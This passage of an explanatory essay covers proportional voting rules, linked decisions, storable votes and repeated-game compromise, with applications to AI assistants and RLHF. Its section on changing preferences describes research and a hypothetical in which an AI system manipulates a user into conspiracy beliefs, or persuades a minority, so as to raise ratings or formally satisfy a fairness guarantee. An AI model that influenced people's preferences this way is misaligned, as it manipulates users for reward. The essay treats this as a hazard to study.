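The method of equal shares can fail a group that stops agreeing partway through. Suppose three people vote in six rounds, so each decision costs 0.5. Persons 2 and 3 always want b. Person 1 wants a in the first three rounds and approves nothing after that. Persons 2 and 3 can buy b for 0.25 each, while person 1 would have to pay 0.5 for a, so b wins the first three rounds. Persons 2 and 3 run out of money only after person 1 has stopped approving anything. Person 1 therefore gets no decisions, despite deserving one for being a third of the voters over three rounds.

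Sequential Phragmén avoids that failure, but it can still miss an outcome that is better for some people and worse for no one. In another example, seven people vote in seven rounds, and five of them always want b. The other two both want a in the first two rounds and different things afterwards. If a wins the first two rounds and b wins the other five, these two people win two rounds each. Sequential Phragmén picks b at the start and later gives each of the two a separate turn, so they win only once each and the five gain nothing. This happens because the rule chooses early winners without information about later rounds, so it can't take into account that the two will never agree again.

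Some of this loss is unavoidable. Chandak and colleagues report that other researchers have proved that no rule can satisfy EJR for all groups without knowing future votes. The method of equal shares satisfies it for groups that agree in every round, but nobody knows whether a rule could do this without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Proportional Approval Voting satisfies it for all groups, but finding the highest-scoring sequence of decisions can take a computer impractically long. A faster version with the same guarantees starts with any sequence and changes one decision at a time until no change improves the score enough.

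### Experiments and the Moral Machine

Chandak and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated voters placed in clusters on a map. Each voter approved the options nearest to them. Picking the most approved option in each of 50 rounds necessarily gave the highest average satisfaction, but in some simulations the least satisfied quarter of voters won almost nothing. The proportional rules spread the wins much more equally, and Proportional Approval Voting usually gave the highest average satisfaction among them.

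The researchers also collected ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people vote on many offices and proposals at once. In Shasta County, districts averaged 32 issues and 1,682 voters. Compared with the counties' actual voting method, Proportional Approval Voting made satisfaction more equal while barely lowering the average.

Their experiment most relevant to AI used the *Moral Machine*, a website where people choose what a self-driving car should do when every option injures someone. Most respondents had answered too few questions for a model to predict their individual views, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries. They generated 100 rounds with 100 options each, and every country's model approved its favourite option. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from each country and used it to make all the decisions.

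The single model picked the same option as a plain count of approvals in 84% of rounds. Training on equal amounts of data from every country therefore did not give every country a proportional say. All rules that aimed for proportional outcomes spread satisfaction more equally among countries and did better for the least satisfied quarter. In a summary of the work, Chandak and colleagues say average satisfaction was only slightly higher under the single model.

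These results come from the options the countries disagreed on most. When the researchers picked options at random, the countries mostly agreed, and combining their preferences was straightforward. Treating each country as one voter also hides disagreements within countries, and no real person saw the decisions. Chandak and colleagues describe the experiment as a starting point and do not recommend automating moral decisions based on it.

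### Sharing decisions without a memory

Under suitable conditions, a system can also divide decisions proportionally with a single fixed rule. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study systems that repeatedly rank items by a weighted sum of their features. Each person has their own ideal weights. The task is to choose one set of weights for everyone, so that a group with a share α of the population agrees with at least a share α of the system's pairwise comparisons.

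Averaging people's weights fails this test if the arrows of the 51 and the 49 point in opposite directions, because the system then sides with the 51 in every comparison. Baharav and colleagues instead use the *angular mean*, which minimises the average squared angle to people's arrows. When the arrows are opposite, this mean lies 49% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, 88.2° from the majority's. If the items' features vary equally in all directions, the chance that two arrows rank a pair of items differently is the angle between them divided by 180°. The system therefore agrees with the 51 on 51% of comparisons and with the 49 on 49%.

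They prove that the angular mean is proportional in this sense for any number of groups, provided the features are distributed this evenly. But people may not gain much from this agreement. In the example, the group's arrow is almost at right angles to both sides' arrows, so the system ranks items almost entirely by features that neither side cares about. Each side wins its share of comparisons largely by coincidence, and the system doesn't account for which comparisons matter most to it.

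When people's views are more similar, the choice of method hardly matters. In the earlier example with detail and warmth, where everyone wants more warmth, the two kinds of average differ by about a tenth of a degree, and both groups agree with about 80% of the system's comparisons. Baharav and colleagues found the same pattern in three real datasets, including the Moral Machine. All the methods they tested easily gave everyone a proportional share, and the methods differed greatly only after the researchers selected people who disagreed more. The angular mean then did much better than ordinary averaging, but a rule that could adapt to each new set of items did better still.

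### Unequal stakes and changing membership

Counting wins makes sense only if the rounds matter about equally. Suppose one round in 100 matters as much as 100 ordinary ones, and it comes first. Sequential Phragmén gives this round to the 51, because they always win the first round. After 100 rounds, the 51 have won 75% of everything at stake and the 49 have won 25%, even though their shares of wins are proportional. Whoever sets the order of the decisions can therefore influence who benefits.

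If the group knows the stakes in advance, it can choose the sequence with the largest Nash product, a method that *Fair Public Decision Making* recommends. The 51 would get the important round and one ordinary round, and the 49 would get the other 98, so both sides would win about half of what is at stake. If the group doesn't know the stakes, people could save up votes for the rounds that matter most to them. Lackner discusses such a method, called *storable votes*, but points out that minorities have to plan well to get their fair share.

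A rule with memory also needs a way to treat people who join later. After 100 rounds of Sequential Phragmén in the running example, everyone has a load of 1. Suppose a newcomer arrives with a load of 0 and wants something nobody else does. The level for the newcomer's option is 1, while A and B are both at about 1.02, so the newcomer wins the next round against 100 others. Starting newcomers at the average load avoids this. But people who leave before a turn they are due still miss it, and anyone who will soon leave has little reason to wait.

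Attendance can also vary between rounds, although Lackner's basic model assumes that the same people vote in every one. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes that artificial delegates vote on behalf of absent people. Each delegate would have to predict what the absent person wants, and a poor prediction could use up that person's turn on something they dislike.

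### When one decision affects the next

To take turns, a group must also be able to decide each round separately. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies cases where constraints between decisions rule out every outcome that would normally count as proportional. For an AI system, consistency can be such a constraint. Chandak and colleagues suggest that several language models could vote on each word of a text, for example to draft a compromise. But alternating between the words of two models that argue for opposite conclusions would produce nonsense. Similarly, if users need the assistant's policy on medicines to stay the same, the 100 rounds become one decision.

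A choice that nobody can undo has a similar effect. Suppose A means publishing a model's weights and B means keeping them private. Sequential Phragmén picks A in the first round, after which the 49 can never win. If the group knows there will be exactly 100 rounds, it can keep the weights private for 49 rounds and then publish them, which gives each side its proportional share of time. If there is no fixed end, publishing at any point gives the 51 almost all the rounds in the long run.

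A decision can also change what people want. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia studied voting with changing preferences before Lackner's work, but Lackner notes that such models essentially concern a single decision whose outcome may change over time. The danger is greater when the system making the decisions can influence the voters. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now rate becoming one at −100, but once he believed in conspiracies, he would rate each further piece of such content at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings he gives at each interaction will therefore influence him whenever it expects more than two interactions.

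The same could happen to a minority. Suppose that ten rounds of A, with some persuasion from the assistant, would convince all of the 49 to prefer A. Everyone would then approve the remaining 90 decisions, and the average approval rate over 100 rounds would be about 95%, compared with 50% if the two sides took turns. The minority would have approved 90 decisions, more than their proportional share of 49, so the outcome would satisfy the proportionality guarantee even though the assistant had helped change their preferences.

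Counting only people's original preferences would remove the reward for changing the minority's votes, but it would also ignore anyone who has sincerely changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues call a related problem *reward lock-in*. For example, if Bob initially believed in conspiracy theories, a system that served only his initial preferences would keep showing them to him. They compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count, and conclude that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

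## How does repetition make honesty and compromise pay?

The rules for taking turns assume that people report their wishes honestly and that somebody enforces the rules. Repetition can help with both, because a person who exaggerates or seizes a decision today may lose out in later decisions.

### Rationing strong claims

In a single decision, everyone can claim to care intensely, so such claims carry no information. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that groups facing many similar decisions can get around this by letting each person claim a high stake only as often as high stakes are expected to occur.

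Suppose two people share the assistant. One always wants full answers and the other always wants referrals. Each round brings a new topic, and the person who gets their way gains their stake in it, which is either 1 or 3. The two values are equally likely, and stakes are independent between people and rounds. If the assistant flips a coin, each person gets their way half the time and gains 2 on average when they do, so each averages 1 per round.

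They would do better if the person with the higher stake always won and a coin settled ties:

| Own stake | Other person's stake | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

The average of the four cases is 1.25. But if there is only one round, both people will claim a stake of 3, and they are back to flipping a coin.

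Suppose many rounds are linked, and each person must claim a 3 in exactly half of them. If the other person's high claims are equally likely to fall in any round, claiming a 3 wins three-quarters of the time and claiming a 1 wins one-quarter. A high claim therefore raises a person's expected gain by half their true stake, or by 1.5 when the stake is 3 and 0.5 when it is 1. Because the number of high claims is fixed, people do best by making them in rounds where their stake really is high.

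The quota still forces some lies, because a person's stakes will rarely be high in exactly half of the rounds. These lies become less important as the number of rounds grows:

| Rounds linked | Average number of forced lies per person | Expected utility per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (coin flip) | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 1.24 |

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a much more general theorem. It covers any decision with finitely many options and finitely many possible utility functions, and any rule that would be efficient if people were honest, meaning that nobody could expect more utility without someone else expecting less. Their mechanism links many copies of the decision, requires each person's reports to match the expected frequencies of the utility functions, and applies the rule to the reports. As the number of copies grows,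 there is an equilibrium in which the share of copies where people lie approaches zero. An honest person gets almost the utility that the rule would give them if everyone were honest, whatever the others do. All other equilibria give people nearly the same utilities, and groups gain almost nothing by coordinating their lies.

The rule's efficiency makes honesty worthwhile. Suppose someone could gain by swapping two of their reports. The others would be no worse off, because they would still face the same mix of reports. Building the swap into the rule would therefore improve it, which means the original rule was not efficient. With more than two people, the mechanism also checks whether a group's reports look like independent draws and replaces them with random ones if they do not.

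Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected one detail of the original theorem, which said that people would lie as rarely as the quota allows. With three or more possible preferences, they may lie more often. Suppose someone with preferences A, A and B in three rounds must report A, B and C once each. They could meet the quota with one lie by reporting A, C, B. But if being treated as a C when they are an A would be terrible for them, they will tell two lies and report A, B, C. The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, so the main conclusion stands.

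### Where quotas go wrong

The designer has to know how often each person's stakes are high. If one of the two people has a stake of 3 in 80% of rounds, but the quota lets them claim high stakes in only half, they get 1.4 per round, compared with 1.3 from coin flips and 1.85 from a quota of 80%. Everyone would like a larger quota, so whoever sets the quotas also decides how much each person counts. The method compares one person's rounds with each other but doesn't specify how to compare different people.

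The theorem also assumes that stakes are independent. If someone cares intensely about every topic for a year and then loses interest, 100 rounds provide much less than 100 rounds' worth of variation, and forced lies become more common. The theorem further assumes that people know their own preferences without needing information that others have. If they do need it, an almost honest equilibrium still exists, but there may be others in which people are far from honest.

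People may also want to opt out. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a seller facing 500 trades who happens to value all her goods highly. The quota makes her report low values for many of them, so she would lose by taking part. They therefore let people reject the whole set of outcomes at the end, which honest participants rarely want to do when there are many trades.

Finally, the gains may arrive slowly. The share of forced lies falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a more refined mechanism for trades between a buyer and a seller that makes the loss shrink exponentially. If the decisions are spread over time, people must also care about later rounds almost as much as earlier ones.

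### Storable votes

Jackson and Sonnenschein developed their theory after seeing the simpler method of storable votes. In Alessandra Casella's original version, people saved votes for later decisions by abstaining. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, instead gave everyone one regular vote per decision and a stock of bonus votes to spend whenever they liked. The side with more votes wins, and a coin settles ties.

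In the example with stakes of 1 and 3, suppose each person has two bonus votes for two rounds. The best strategy is to spend both in the first round if the stake is 3 and save them otherwise. This gives each person 1.125 per round, the same as a quota over two rounds, but the rule does not require anyone to know how often stakes are high.

Storable votes can also protect a large minority. If the 49 spend all their bonus votes on one of two rounds, they cast 147 votes in that round. If the 51 spread theirs evenly, they cast only 102 in each round, so the 49 win one round. The 51 can prevent this only by guessing which round the 49 chose and concentrating their own bonus votes there. A minority of fewer than 40 out of 100 would lose both rounds even if the majority spread its votes evenly.

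The optimal strategy is hard to calculate with more people or more decisions, so Casella and colleagues tested the method on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. A computer drew each student's stake in each proposal at random, and the students earned money when the vote went their way. On the researchers' scale, 0 means a random choice whenever the group disagrees, and 100 means that the side with the larger total stake always wins:

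| Group size | Ordinary voting (theory) | Storable votes, two proposals (theory) | Storable votes, three proposals (theory) | Average gain in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 53 | 38 points |
| 3 | 86 | 80 to 86 | 81 | −3 points |
| 6 | 81 | 87 | 86 | 4 points |

Storable votes help most when there are two people, because ordinary voting always ends in a tie when they disagree. With three people, ordinary voting already works well, and storable votes can let one person who has saved votes overrule the other two in the last round, even if that person cares less about the decision.

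The students rarely used the optimal strategy, but nearly all tended to cast more votes when they had more at stake. This was enough to capture, on average, 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting. The result is encouraging for small committees whose members disagree about different things at different times. It provides little evidence about a lasting conflict between two fixed groups, because the computer drew new preferences for each student on every proposal.

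### Why groups might keep to a compromise

Quotas and storable votes need someone to count claims and enforce the result. But a compromise can sometimes last without enforcement if the groups would lose more than they would gain by breaking it.

Suppose a fair draw decides each round whether the 51 or the 49 choose the policy on medicines. If there is only one round, the group drawn takes its favourite, A or B. If there are many, the groups could agree to choose C every time. If either group broke the agreement, both would go back to taking their favourites permanently. Let δ be the weight people put on the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if they are impatient or think there may not be another round.

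1. A group that is drawn and breaks the agreement gets 1 in this round instead of c, so it gains 1 − c.
2. From the next round on, it gets its favourite half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5. It therefore loses c − 0.5 in every later round.
3. The later rounds have a total weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ).
4. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if (c − 0.5) × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1 − c. This simplifies to δ ≥ 2(1 − c).

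If c is 0.8, δ must be at least 0.4, so a group that sees only a 40% chance of another round, but is otherwise patient, has no reason to break the agreement. If c is 0.6, δ must be at least 0.8, and if c is 0.5 or less, no δ is high enough to sustain the agreement.

This depends on both groups having a good chance of being in power. If one group is drawn with probability q, it will keep the agreement only if δ is at least (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c at 0.8 and q at 0.75, the threshold rises to 0.8. Under majority rule, the 51 decide every round, so they lose nothing by choosing A each time. The threshold also rises when power changes hands slowly. If the group in power has a 90% chance of keeping it in the next round, the threshold is about 0.77, even though each side rules half the time in the long run.

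In *The dynamics of political compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000) study a more realistic version, in which the party in power decides how to divide benefits and the parties' strength changes over time. They find that the ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last took power. They also find that requiring a supermajority can reduce compromise, even though it is meant to restrain the party in power.

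In the running example, suppose a constitution requires whoever is in power to choose C with a probability of at least 50%. A group that breaks the agreement then gains 0.1 instead of 0.2, and loses 0.15 instead of 0.3 in each later round. Both amounts halve, so the threshold stays at 0.4 and the agreement is no easier to keep. The rule does help the losing side if the agreement breaks down.

More patience doesn't always help either. In the legislative model in *On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009), one kind of compromise lasts only if legislators discount the future neither too little nor too much. This range widens as the number of legislators grows, so compromise is in that sense easier in a larger legislature.

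### The folk theorem

The agreement on C is one case of a general result called the *folk theorem*, so named because many game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published a full proof. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, states it for a game that the same players repeat without end, seeing each other's past moves and caring about their long-run average payoff. A set of average payoffs is possible in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by some combination of moves and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

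In the proof, the players follow a schedule of moves that produces the desired averages. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player down to the minimum, so nobody gains by departing. Punishing someone forever may also hurt the punishers, which makes the threat hard to believe. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed that the theorem still holds when threats must be credible. In that version, the players punish for a long but limited time and then return to the schedule.

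Repetition can also sustain turn-taking in this way. In an example from *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960), the first player can either take 2 and leave 1 for the second, or let the second decide which of them gets 6 while the other gets nothing. If they play once, the second player would keep the 6, so the first takes the 2. If they play repeatedly, the second player can announce that the 6 will alternate between them, which gives each an average of 3. If the threat is to go back to 2 and 1 in every later round, this works when the players value the next round at least about 0.7 times as much as the current one.

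But the folk theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the running example with a fair draw between the two groups, each group can guarantee itself only 0.5. Patient groups could settle on C every time, or on a mix of C and A that gives the 51 an average of 0.875 and the 49 only 0.5. They could even choose C in 60% of rounds and D, which is worth 0.2 to everyone, in the rest. Everyone would then average 0.56, and either side might stick to this arrangement only because it expects punishment for proposing anything else.

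Sorin therefore distinguishes between enabling cooperation and enforcing it. Aumann and Sorin showed in 1989 that repetition leads to cooperation in certain two-player games, but they assumed that the players have the same interests, limited memories and some uncertainty about each other. Most groups with conflicting preferences must still agree on which equilibrium to play.

### When people can act together

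The folk theorem considers only whether one player can gain by breaking an agreement, but in politics, whole groups break agreements together. Under majority voting, even all 100 people voting for B in every round is an equilibrium, because no single person can change the result. But the 51 could easily agree to vote for A instead.

Aumann studied equilibria that survive such joint changes in 1959. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can change their strategies together so that all of them gain. To work out which outcomes meet this condition, he looked at what groups can achieve in a single round. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, distinguishes two kinds of power:

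- A group can *force* a result if it has one joint plan that gives all its members at least that much, whatever the others do.
- The others *cannot prevent* a result if, for everything they might do, the group has a reply that gives all its members at least that much.

If a group can force a result, the others cannot prevent it, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose two allies, who choose together, face an opponent, and each side chooses left or right. If both sides choose left, the first ally gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both choose right, the second gains 1 and the first loses 1. If they choose differently, both allies get 0. When the allies know the opponent's choice, they can choose the opposite and both avoid a loss, so the opponent cannot prevent them from both getting at least 0. But if the allies have to commit to a plan first, the opponent can always make one of them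 lose.

The *β-core* contains the outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members when the others do all they can to stop it. Aumann proved that the average payoffs in strong equilibria of the endlessly repeated game are exactly those in the β-core of the single game. The second kind of power matters here because punishment takes place over many rounds. A group that has broken an agreement can see how the others punish it and adjust, so the punishment works only if it keeps the group from gaining however the group responds.

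In the running example, the result depends on how each round is decided. Under majority voting, the 51 can force A by acting together, so the β-core contains only A in every round, and even endless repetition does not protect the 49. Suppose instead that the 100 people take turns deciding, one round each, and that each cycle of 100 rounds counts as a single game. If the 51 break an agreement on C, the others can choose B on their turns, which limits the 51 to an average of 0.51. In the same way, the 49 could get at most 0.49 by breaking it. A group with members from both sides cannot give them all more than 0.8, because no combination of policies does so. C is therefore in the β-core.

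Repetition sometimes cannot produce a stable agreement. In the Condorcet cycle over accuracy, speed and warmth, suppose each person values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.8 and their last at 0. If they divide the rounds equally among the three options, each person gets 0.6 on average. But persons 2 and 3 can outvote person 1 and choose warmth every time, which gives them 0.8 and 1. Every other division also leaves some pair able to do better, so the β-core is empty under majority voting.

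In Aumann's theorem, people can also punish a group when doing so is not in their own interest. *Refinements of the β-core and the strong equilibrium and the Aumann proposition* (1988) instead requires people outside the group to respond in the way that is best for themselves. The modified strong equilibria then all lie in a similarly modified β-core, but the paper does not establish that the two are the same, as they are in Aumann's theorem.

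### What makes an agreement break down

If everyone knows that round 100 is the last, the group drawn in that round will take its favourite, since the others will have no later round in which to punish it. The outcome of round 100 is then settled in advance, so a group has no reason to compromise in round 99 either. *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains how the same reasoning extends back to the first round. An uncertain end avoids the problem. If the relationship has a 1% chance of ending after each round, it also lasts 100 rounds on average, but δ can be as high as 0.99 and the groups can easily keep to C. Quotas and storable votes work even with a known last round, because they don't rely on people punishing each other.

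If A means publishing a model's weights, punishment cannot reverse it. The 51 would get 1 instead of 0.8 in every later round, so they will not stick to C, however patient they are.

Punishment requires people to notice when someone breaks an agreement. If the other side notices only one violation in ten, the threshold for δ in the running example rises from 0.4 to about 0.87. This matters for an AI assistant because users do not normally see its answers to other people. False alarms also do harm, because they set off punishments that nobody deserves. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that in many repeated games where people have private information, every equilibrium falls well short of efficiency.

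*A changing population.* Someone who will soon leave the group has a low δ, and a new member may not know about old agreements.

### Could AI feedback use these methods?

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) applies a related idea to language models that summarise claims from several sources. It scores each source over many claims. As the number of claims grows, the score reflects the source's honesty more reliably, and the gain the source could still make by departing from the truth shrinks exponentially. Like linked decisions, this method relies on random variation averaging out over many reports, but it does not limit how often a source may make a particular claim.

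Ordinary comparisons in RLHF don't record how strongly people feel. A quota could in principle help, by letting annotators mark a limited number of their preferences as strong. But it matters which comparisons share a quota, because people can sometimes gain by marking preferences that aren't their strongest. Suppose each of the 100 people compares every pair among A, B and C and may mark two of their three preferences as strong, and a strong preference counts double. If everyone marks the pairs that matter most to them, C beats A by 98 to 51 and beats B by 102 to 49. But the 51 can do better by marking their preference for A over C instead of the one for C over B. A then beats C by 102 to 98, and also beats B.

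The quota fails here because all three comparisons help settle the same decision. It would work better across separate topics, such as medicines, law and politics, if the system's policy on each topic depended only on the answers about that topic. The 51 would then have to give up influence on one topic to gain it on another. A reward model that learns shared features from all the answers would weaken this separation, because a strong claim about law could also change how the system answers questions about medicines.
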